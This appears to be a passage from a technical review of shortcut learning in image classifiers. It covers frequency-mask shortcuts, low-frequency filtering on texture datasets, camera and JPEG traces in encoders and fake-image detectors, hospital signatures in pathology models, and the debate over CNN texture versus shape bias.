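A classifier outputs a class even when an image is unlike any in its training data. Under heavy filtering, it may assign most inputs to one class, which will then have both a high true positive rate and a high false positive rate, the combination the 2023 criterion requires. The difference between the two rates is more informative, because it is zero for a network whose output doesn't depend on the image. The difference was 68 points for zebras in the ordinary ResNet-18 and 43 points for Siamese cats in the network trained on stylized images, so neither result is only a default answer.

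The evidence for default answers is stronger on ImageNet-SCT. With images filtered through the same Siamese-cat map, the network trained on stylized images assigned 93 percent of tabby cats to the Siamese-cat class, but also 74 percent of all other images. With the container-ship map, the ordinary ResNet-18 was less likely to classify fishing vessels as container ships than it was to classify other images that way (21 percent compared with 34 percent).

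False positives were dropped in 2025, which removed the only check on whether a network also assigns images from other classes to the mask's class. On ImageNet, even a small false-positive rate can mean many errors, because images from other classes outnumber those from any one class by 999 to 1. Suppose that a network recognises half the images of a class through that class's mask and assigns 1 percent of all other images to that class. With 50 images per class, it would get 25 images right and wrongly assign about 500 others to the class.

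Searching through thousands of masks makes the problem worse. Suppose a network ignored the content of heavily filtered images and assigned every image filtered with the same mask to one of the thousand classes, chosen at random for each mask. Among 2,000 masks, the chance that at least one would trigger a given class is $1-0.999^{2000}$, or about 86 percent. The search would then find perfect shortcuts for about 860 classes, even though the network had recognised nothing. The actual networks had only one to three classes with shortcuts at $t=0.9$, so they don't behave like this extreme case. But to pass the lowest threshold, a mask needs to trigger the class for only a tenth of its images, so the figures of 343 to 781 classes could include many chance matches.

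A natural control would be to filter the zebra images with a thousand random masks of the same size and measure how often the network still classifies them as zebras. None of the Twente studies reports such a comparison. The hierarchical search generates random masks, but it uses them as candidates and keeps the best, and Wang and colleagues plot the lowest loss found so far, not the typical loss. From the second stage on, the candidates also lie within a set of frequencies already chosen for the class, so even their average loss would not represent that of masks drawn from the whole spectrum.

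A random mask of the same size as the map would not be a fair control, because a random 5 percent of coefficients holds about 5 percent of an image's energy on average, while a map containing the lowest frequencies could hold more than half. A better control would shuffle each map's coefficients among positions at the same distance from zero frequency. The shuffled mask would keep as many low, middle and high frequencies as the original, with roughly the same energy, and would differ only in which frequencies it keeps at each distance.

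Many different masks may work. When Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search five times, the selected frequencies varied, but the filtered images showed similar textures. They concluded that a shortcut corresponds to a spatial pattern and has no fixed set of frequencies. The zebra's stripes are therefore a more plausible shortcut than any particular list of coefficients, and a single map can't show which frequencies the network needs. Locating frequency shortcuts directly is still an unsolved problem according to He and colleagues, whose training method builds on the group's work. They also note that nobody has examined how robust the measure is.

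## Shortcuts at low frequencies and traces of the camera

Removing frequencies from an image usually lowers a network's accuracy. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Utku Şirin and colleagues (2026) found tasks where removing the lowest frequencies raises it. They mostly chose images in which fine patterns matter more than outlines: microscope images of colorectal tissue (14 classes), photographs of clothes in different fabrics (27 classes), close-ups of ground such as leaves and grass (40 classes), and a mixture of real photographs and AI-generated pictures (2 classes). They also tested images of galaxies and satellite images of land use, where shape and texture both matter, and used CIFAR-10 for comparison.

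### Removing the lowest diagonals

The researchers split each image with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. For one colour channel of $N$ by $N$ pixels, it is

$$C(u,v)=\alpha_u\alpha_v\sum_{a,b}x(a,b)\cos\frac{\pi(2a+1)u}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2b+1)v}{2N},$$

where $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ are scaling constants. Here $u$ and $v$ count half-cycles, so $u=1$ with $v=0$ is a single gradient from light to dark across the picture. The transform treats the image as if it continued in a mirror beyond its borders, which avoids the artificial jump at the edges that may have affected the Twente group's maps.

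Coefficients with the same $u+v$ lie on one diagonal of the grid, and Şirin and colleagues treat each diagonal as one frequency component. The first diagonal contains only $C(0,0)$, the average of the channel. Removing the first $k$ diagonals deletes $k(k+1)/2$ coefficients per channel. Accuracy on the fabrics was highest with 17 diagonals removed, which deletes 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel (0.3 percent).

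They ran a sufficiency test, in which they removed diagonals from the training and test images and trained a new network each time, and a reliance test, in which they removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if it relies mainly on the lowest diagonals and if removing those diagonals from both training and test images raises in-distribution accuracy. This differs from the usual definition, in which a shortcut helps on in-distribution data.

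By this definition, ResNet-50 had low-frequency shortcuts on all four texture tasks. Removing the lowest diagonals raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10 points, and from 84 to 88 percent on the tissue images. On CIFAR-10, the network relied more evenly on the different diagonals, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The galaxy and land-use networks also relied heavily on the lowest diagonals, but removing them lowered accuracy by about one point, so the researchers do not count this reliance as a shortcut.

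Removing low diagonals helped most in fog. Light fog added to the test images lowered the accuracy of networks trained on whole images by as much as 70 points, and the filtering raised accuracy by up to 40. But fog consists mostly of low frequencies, and the researchers filtered the images after adding it, so the filter also removed much of the fog. They also tried filtering the images both before and after adding fog, but the fogged images were still filtered last. The gain is good evidence that filtering protects a classifier from fog, but much weaker evidence that the network has learned better features. Under Gaussian blur, which damages fine detail, removing low frequencies helped in some cases and hurt in others.

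NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object against six kinds of background, such as grass, rock, water and dim light, provides a more natural test. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four backgrounds and tested it on one of the other two. Removing low diagonals raised accuracy by 8 points in one case and 4 in the other, and seven other combinations of backgrounds gave similar results. The filter removes the overall colour and brightness of a background such as a lake, but not the lake itself.

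### Lighting as another explanation

Şirin and colleagues describe the lowest frequencies as background features, such as shading and camera effects. Filtering them out also makes the images more alike, which could make the task easier even if the network never took a shortcut. The table gives results from their appendix that help to assess this possibility, as percent accuracy averaged over six training settings in each column. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and the vision transformer is small.

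| Diagonals removed | Terrain, ResNet-50 with SGD | Terrain, ResNet-50 with Adam | Tissue, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 82.1 |
| 8 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 82.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the first diagonal, which amounts to subtracting each image's average colour. On terrain with SGD, this step accounts for 7.0 points of the maximum gain of 7.8.

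Average colour might be a shortcut, for example if photographers took most pictures of one kind of gravel on sunny afternoons. It might also be a nuisance, because sunlight, exposure and the strength of a tissue stain all change an image's colour without changing its class. In that case, subtracting the average helps because the network no longer has to learn to ignore it. Both explanations predict the gain in the table. The reliance test doesn't distinguish between them either, because a network that was not trained on images with an average of zero may fail on them whether or not brightness predicted the class.

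The in-distribution gain counts slightly against the shortcut explanation. If training and test images come from the same source, a link between colour and class should hold in both, and using it should help. If using it hurts instead, this suggests that the network memorised the colours of particular training images, which is closer to overfitting, or that the two sets differ more than the label "in-distribution" implies.

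Filtering doesn't even out everything about the lighting. A pixel's brightness is roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share it reflects. Under uniform light $L$, with reflectance $R(a,b)$ and average reflectance $\bar R$, subtracting the average leaves

$$L\,R(a,b)-L\bar R=L\big(R(a,b)-\bar R\big).$$

The contrast of the remaining detail still scales with the light, so dim pictures still have low contrast. But the researchers also rescaled the images using the mean and standard deviation of each filtered training set. Filtering removes differences in average colour, which reduces the standard deviation, so the rescaling amplifies the fine detail. Since networks learn faint features slowly, this could raise accuracy by itself.

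Most of the study's many controls address things other than lighting. On terrain, the gain appeared in all twelve combinations of optimiser and settings for ResNet-50. Across four architectures and three datasets, filtering helped in ten of twelve cases, and the exceptions were two vision transformers on fabrics. Two controls do bear on lighting. Filtering only the brightness channel, or only the colour channels, helped less than filtering both, so neither a brightness difference nor a colour cast explains the whole effect. Filtering the whole image at once generally worked better than filtering it in small blocks, which is consistent with a cue spread widely over the picture, such as lighting or background.

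The most direct control would standardise the brightness and contrast of each image separately and leave the other low frequencies in place. Another would vary brightness and colour at random during training. Şirin and colleagues report neither. If either produced the same gain, the first diagonal would still be a problem for the network, but the problem and its remedy would already be well known.

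### Pretrained models and smaller images

Şirin and colleagues also tested foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge general datasets, by training a single linear layer on top of each. On terrain images, removing low diagonals raised the accuracy of DINOv2, an 86-million-parameter model trained on unlabelled images, by 1.5 points, and by up to 4 points when the images were corrupted. The accuracy of DINOv3, which is about ten times larger, stayed level at first and then declined. CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply without the first four diagonals.

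Two models built for tissue images differed in a similar way. Hibou-L kept its accuracy of about 90 percent when the researchers removed the first few diagonals, while CONCH, which learned from images paired with text, lost accuracy quickly. On whole images, CONCH scored 82 percent, less than the much smaller ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

Unlike in the earlier comparisons, the researchers kept the foundation models frozen, so only the final layer could adapt to filtered images. CLIP's performance may therefore have dropped because its features depend on low frequencies, or because images without an average colour are too unlike anything in its training data.

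Shrinking the images made the networks depend more on the lowest frequencies. On terrain, the measured contribution of the first diagonal rose from 28 percent at 224 pixels to 41 percent at 112 and 47 percent at 56. On tissue, it rose from 24 to 35 percent. Shrinking a close-up of gravel destroys the texture that identifies it and leaves its colour, whereas a small picture of a ship still shows its outline. This may explain the finding that classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images rely on relatively high frequencies, which seems to conflict with the results for terrain and tissue.

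### How a camera leaves its mark

Cameras also leave traces at high frequencies. A lens softens some parts of a picture, the sensor adds noise, software sharpens edges, and the camera usually saves the result as a JPEG file. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the cosine transform to each block and rounds off the coefficients, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. The rounding removes some fine detail and leaves faint steps where blocks meet. People rarely notice this at high quality settings. But if pictures of one class tend to come from different cameras than pictures of another, such traces help predict the label.

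Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of image processing and of the camera in 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output. With the best encoders, which had learned from captioned pictures, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80 percent of the time. To test for traces of the camera, the researchers covered the central 95 percent of each photograph so that its subject would give little help. Using the remaining border, the classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20 percent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 percent with some. There were nine manufacturers, so chance was 11 percent.

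These traces can also interfere with matching images by content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to match the two pictures of each. Some encoders were almost always right when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query picture, but their success rate could fall below 85 percent when the wrong candidates came from the same type as the query picture.

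To find out where this sensitivity comes from, the same group measured how strongly JPEG settings correlate with class in ImageNet (*Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They used Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 when one determines the other. It was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version, which has about 22,000 categories. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to JPEG settings. Both correlations are small, however, and with so many classes, even random pairing would give roughly 0.03 and 0.04 unless one corrects for it.

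Because the two versions of ImageNet differ in other ways too, the researchers also created correlations of their own. They assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. A chosen share of images received the settings of their class, and the rest received random ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured how far compression distracted it, using a classifier that labels a test image by its most similar training images. They computed

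$$\Delta_p=\big|A_{\text{pos-same}}-A_{\text{neg-same}}\big|.$$

$A_{\text{pos-same}}$ is the accuracy when compression helps, because training images of the correct class share the test image's JPEG settings and all others have different ones. $A_{\text{neg-same}}$ is the accuracy when the arrangement is reversed. The two are equal for a network that ignores compression.

The distraction $\Delta_p$ grew with the correlation. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, though not noticeably for weak correlations, and rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training set. This matches the standard definition of a shortcut. The networks' output also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to the classes, so the networks seem to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. The deeper layers discarded much of this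 information in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept it when the training set had a strong artificial correlation.

To study camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million captioned web images that still had a record of their settings. The settings correlated with the topic of the caption. Pictures with captions about football, for example, were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Networks trained on a subset where these correlations were stronger were more affected by the camera and worse at recognising content. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence for JPEG, because choosing images to strengthen the correlation also changed the mix of topics.

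The researchers did not measure the spatial frequencies of these traces, but they found that adding blurred images to the training set made a network noticeably less sensitive to compression and other processing, with little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Blurring mainly removes high frequencies, so the traces of the camera probably extend to lower frequencies.

### Naming the source of a photograph

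If datasets differ in their cameras, file formats and subjects, a network should be able to identify which dataset an image came from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN, to do this for three large web collections, using a million training images from each. It classified 82.0 percent of new images correctly, compared with 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

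They then turned the images grey, split them at a frequency radius of 40 and trained a new network on each part. The high-frequency network reached 79.2 percent accuracy and the low-frequency network 70.4 percent. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for this network, the high-pass filter kept about 90 percent of the coefficients but only about a fifth of the energy. Fine detail alone is therefore nearly enough to identify the collection, and coarse layout is less informative. Each image's average colour alone gave 48.5 percent, mainly because one collection is much darker than the other two.

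Much of the 79.2 percent accuracy probably reflects image content rather than camera and compression traces. A network given only the outlines of objects, drawn by another program, scored 73.2 percent, and outlines survive a high-pass filter. Zeng and colleagues also passed the images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a short code and rebuilds it. This should suppress many low-level traces, but accuracy fell only to 77.4 percent. These tests show what information is enough to reach a given accuracy, so they don't establish which frequency band the network trained on whole images used.

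### Fake-image detectors that learn the file format

Detectors of AI-generated pictures are meant to rely on faint traces, which makes it hard to keep them from relying on the wrong ones. GenImage, a widely used collection for this task, stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated pictures as PNG files, which lose no detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave real, uncompressed portraits to a detector trained on part of this collection. It classified 80.5 percent of them as real. After JPEG compression, it classified 94.8 percent as real at a quality of 95 and 100 percent at a quality of 60. Only the compression had changed, so the detector was partly responding to JPEG.

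Retraining a ResNet-50 detector on images with matched compression and similar sizes raised its average accuracy across eight image generators from 71.7 to 82.7 percent, with less than a quarter of the training data.

This affects one of Şirin and colleagues' texture tasks, which uses real and generated pictures from GenImage. Removing low frequencies makes compression traces a larger part of what remains. In another GenImage test, they trained on pictures from one generator and tested on pictures from another, and removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 25 points. A difference between JPEG and PNG could carry over from one generator to the next. Their description of the data doesn't mention matching the formats first. If they didn't, the gain may partly come from swapping a low-frequency cue for a spurious high-frequency one.

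Matching the content of real and fake pictures doesn't remove the problem. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt real photographs with an image generator's autoencoder. The copies looked identical to the originals but had stronger high frequencies, probably because JPEG compression had weakened them in the originals. A frequency-based detector flagged 93 percent of the copies as fake, but far fewer after the researchers masked a small part of the spectrum at the high end. Some of that drop could come from losing real evidence of forgery, but they consider it too large for that to explain all of it.

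Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, provide the clearest controlled experiment. They trained three detectors on the same real and generated pictures. For one they compressed both kinds at random, for another only the real pictures, and for the third only the generated ones. They then measured how compressing a test image $x$ at level $l$ changed the detector's score $C$, the estimated probability that the image is fake:

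$$\Delta_l(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x).$$

If compression only hides the evidence, real images should look slightly more fake to the detector and fake images slightly more real, so the two average shifts should roughly cancel. If the detector has learned compression as a cue, both shifts should go in the same direction. The size of their sum, averaged over compression levels, can range from 0 to 2. It was 0.05 for the detector trained with random compression of both real and fake images, 1.06 for the one trained with only real images compressed, and 0.88 for the one trained with only fake images compressed. The second detector was biased towards "real" and the third towards "fake", a difference that can only have come from the training data.

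Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors for biases from compression, resizing, rotation and loss of colour, and found some bias in every one. Under JPEG compression, the predictions of the two detectors that explicitly use frequency information shifted towards "real". For one of the two, average accuracy on the main test set even rose, so an ordinary robustness test would have missed the bias.

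### Hospital signatures in medical images

Hospitals leave traces in medical images much as cameras do in photographs, through their staining chemicals, scanners and software. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 tissue images from five centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3 percent accuracy but the cancer type with only 83 percent.

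The researchers also examined the mistakes of a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours did. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found that information about the hospital also affects predictions for whole slides when hospital and diagnosis correlate in the training data.

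Stain colour is largely a low-frequency property, but it does not seem to account for the whole signature. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which standardising the stain and statistically correcting the models' output together still left a drop in accuracy between hospitals.

Frequency tests alone can't show whether a network relies on features specific to a hospital or on a property of the patient. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks still performed well on images that had lost most of their high frequencies, and on high-pass images with no discernible anatomy. They could have been detecting traces of the equipment, but they also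 performed well when the researchers used images from a single hospital location or a single type of machine, and the researchers found no difference in acquisition that could explain the results.

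## How frequency reliance relates to texture bias

Texture bias is the tendency to classify an object by its surface pattern when the pattern and the object's shape suggest different classes. It is not the same as reliance on high frequencies, because texture and shape are not frequency bands, and a network can become less biased towards texture while depending more on fine detail. People often equate the two. Zeng and colleagues, for example, write that high-frequency bands typically capture texture while low-frequency ones represent general structure. Because the two differ, a measurement of texture bias is not necessarily evidence for premise 2, that trained CNNs use the class information in high frequencies.

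### Why texture is not a frequency band

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made texture bias famous. It defines texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that the pattern has the same statistical properties wherever one samples it. It defines an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. By these definitions, many bottles packed side by side are a texture, even though a single bottle is a shape. Neither definition depends on how fine the pattern is.

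Consider a zebra-like pattern of vertical stripes, 8 pixels dark and 8 pixels light, on an image 224 pixels wide. One cycle takes 16 pixels, so the pattern makes 14 cycles across the image, far below the limit of 112. Sharp-edged stripes also contain harmonics, which are waves at multiples of the basic frequency. With $\theta=2\pi\cdot 14a/224$ at pixel column $a$, the pattern is approximately

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta+\frac{\sin 3\theta}{3}+\frac{\sin 5\theta}{5}+\frac{\sin 7\theta}{7}\right),$$

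with waves at 14, 42, 70 and 98 cycles. The 14-cycle wave holds about 82 percent of the energy, and the other three only sharpen the edges of the stripes.

A simple outline, such as the edge in an image whose left half is dark and right half is light, contains waves at every odd number of cycles from 1 to 111. A sharp boundary therefore contains frequencies from across the whole range.

A low-pass filter at $r=20$ would leave the stripes softer but still clearly visible, and would blur the outline. A high-pass filter at the same radius would remove most of the stripes' energy and keep the outline as a thin line. In this example, removing high frequencies damages the shape more than the texture.

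Phase scrambling shows that the arrangement of the waves matters as well as their energy. Take a photograph of one bottle with Fourier transform $F$, keep every amplitude and replace every phase with a random one $\psi$:

$$\tilde x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(|F|\,e^{j\psi}\big),\qquad \psi(-u,-v)=-\psi(u,v).$$

The second condition keeps the pixel values real. The new image has exactly the same energy at every frequency, but its waves no longer line up to form edges. The bottle becomes a texture, a cloudy noise that looks much the same everywhere. Scrambling a leopard's coat leaves blotches of about the right size but no spots. None of these images can be distinguished from its original by band energy alone.

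Some researchers therefore measure the two preferences separately. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) scores each network on shape versus texture, and separately on its accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) builds 1,200 grey images that combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. Each contains a blurred object and the fine contours of a different one, so a network that classifies an image by its high frequencies may well be relying on shape.

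### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but almost no texture. CNNs recognised far fewer of them than people did, but the networks had trained only on photographs and may have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers then made cue-conflict images using style transfer, which applies the texture of one picture to another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Four ImageNet-trained CNNs had classified all the source pictures correctly.

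Ten people saw the images for a fraction of a second each and chose among 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9 percent. AlexNet, an early CNN, scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. The researchers also noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

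The researchers suspected that ImageNet itself was responsible, because a network can do well on it using small patches alone. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, can only combine evidence from small patches, without using how they are arranged. With patches 9 pixels wide, its top five answers included the correct class for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helps to predict the class. The same BagNet's top-five accuracy was only 10 percent when trained and tested on this set, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79 percent. Training on stylized images also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent.

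The BagNet result is about locality, which is also different from frequency. A 9-pixel patch is too small to hold a full cycle of the 16-pixel stripes, but it still has an average colour and brightness, which come mainly from low frequencies.

The stylized network performed better than the ordinary one on images with nearly every distortion the researchers tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but worse on blurred ones. If texture bias and reliance on high frequencies were the same thing, a network that had lost most of its texture bias should have been less sensitive to blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings added high-frequency detail to the training images and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Its shape bias and its dependence on fine detail seem to have increased together.

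### Augmentation and training objective

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained networks to label ambiguous images either by shape or by texture. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster. CNNs can learn shape when the labels require it, but the experiment doesn't show which cue they rely on when both predict the label.

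Hermann and colleagues found that data augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random, had a larger influence. A standard recipe crops each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent and also raised it in the other three architectures. The researchers had expected this because a random crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of texture.

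Cropping also changes frequencies. In the smallest crops, stripes that made 14 cycles across the whole picture make only about 4, each about 57 pixels wide. Networks trained on random crops are more texture-biased, even though this training exposes them to the same texture over a wide range of frequencies, which should make it hard to tie a texture to any one band.

Other augmentations point the same way. The table shows results for ResNet-50 when the researchers applied one alteration to half of the training images.

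| Alteration | Main effect on the image | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Sobel filter | Keeps edges, removes smooth areas | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | Removes fine detail | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | Changes colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | Obscures faint detail | 30.7% | 75.6% |

Sobel filtering, which weakens low frequencies, and blurring, which weakens high ones, raised shape bias by almost the same amount, as did colour distortion. So we can't tell from the shape-bias score which frequencies a network has learned to use. When Hermann and colleagues combined colour distortion, blur and noise with milder cropping, stronger settings and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2 percent, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

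The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0 percent. Ordinary training gave 21.9 percent, but training on labels with SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4, so the augmentations probably explain most of SimCLR's increase. Among other objectives that don't use labels, predicting how far a picture had been rotated gave 32.3 percent, and recognising altered copies of single images gave 14.4.

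Texture-biased networks also contain information about shape. Using only the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier identified the shape in 77.9 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6 percent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 and 80.9 percent. Much of the shape information was lost between these layers and the final classification.

### Three objections to cue conflict

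Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what cue conflict measures. They argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow whichever is more conspicuous, even if it depends on that cue less in ordinary photographs. They also raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiment.

One objection to cue-conflict images is that style transfer doesn't isolate texture, because it also carries over colours and pieces of contour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Across many networks, accuracy on the "texture" of cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, which shouldn't happen if the textures contained no shape. Accuracy on the "shape" correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and hardly with accuracy on silhouettes.

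Another objection is that the texture fills the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking the texture outside the object raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 21.4 to 66.3 percent. Shrinking the masked images to half their size raised it to 87.7 percent. Shrinking also doubles the texture's frequency relative to the pixel grid, so a network that relied on texture because it preferred fine detail should not have moved towards shape, unless the shrinking erased the texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) similarly reports that shape bias rose in all of its models as the background texture became more transparent.

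The remaining objection is that the human scores may overstate people's preference for shape. Participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own human study, but those participants did not see cue-conflict images, so the size of the icon effect is unknown. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the textures in cue-conflict images, the participants' agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect textures that were hard to identify.

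Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio itself, because a network that identifies 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent. Their alternative uses 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. Each image presents only one cue. For each image, Kim and colleagues record the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among the network's answers, then average $1/r_i$ separately for shape and texture. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the texture average made up 0.49 of the sum of the two, compared with a texture share of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, they chose the classes so that both cues would be about equally recognisable, which makes a result near 0.5 likely for a typical network. Since the cues never compete, the score measures how well a network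 can use each one, not which it relies on when they conflict.

The same test gives some evidence that reliance on high frequencies can change without a change in texture bias. In 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the preference for shape or texture, although the cue-conflict test had shown a large shift towards shape. Other studies found that adversarial training reduces reliance on high frequencies, at least on small images, but they used different networks, so the comparison is indirect.

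### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on each type of information instead of using images with conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories, suppressed one type of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide. A 6 by 6 grid, with 37-pixel pieces, suppressed local shape as well. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if they are similar, so it smooths surfaces and mostly preserves strong edges. They suppressed colour by turning the images grey.

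Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. The modern recipe for ResNet-50 uses longer training, more augmentation and stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting).

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
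| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28 percent on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training raised the 28 percent figure to 62 percent in the same architecture, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the heavy reliance on local shape. However, EfficientNet still relied heavily on local shape despite a demanding training recipe.

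The pattern also held for most classes in the full set of a thousand. A standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 percent of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24 percent under local shape suppression, and 88 percent of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included corn, spider's webs, stone walls and zebras, which makes sense for zebras because a 37-pixel piece of one still has stripes. Among networks trained on other kinds of images, satellite and aerial image classifiers depended heavily on texture, and many medical ones on colour.

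However, the table doesn't fully support the paper's title. Suppressing texture reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. It also reduced the network's accuracy slightly more than suppressing global shape did. The network therefore relied on texture more than people did, and at least as much as on the overall arrangement of the object's parts. The global-shape test is also mild. Even people lost only 3.5 percent, probably because a 75-pixel piece often contains a whole head or wheel.

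Shuffling also creates a new straight edge wherever two pieces meet that were not neighbours, and a network may fail because of these edges rather than the lost shape. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image and laid them over the original, which added the edges without shuffling the image. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Grid | Standard ResNet-50, lines only | Standard ResNet-50, shuffled | Modern ResNet-50, lines only | Modern ResNet-50, shuffled |
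|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| 4 by 4 | 80.9 | 54.8 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| 8 by 8 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 34.4 |

They conclude that the lines alone don't explain the effect, which is right for the standard network. But the lines alone still took away 46 points on the 8 by 8 grid, about half as much as the shuffling. For the modern network on the 4 by 4 grid, the lines account for most of the loss. The overlaid lines also interrupt some real contours, so not all of this loss comes from the artificial edges.

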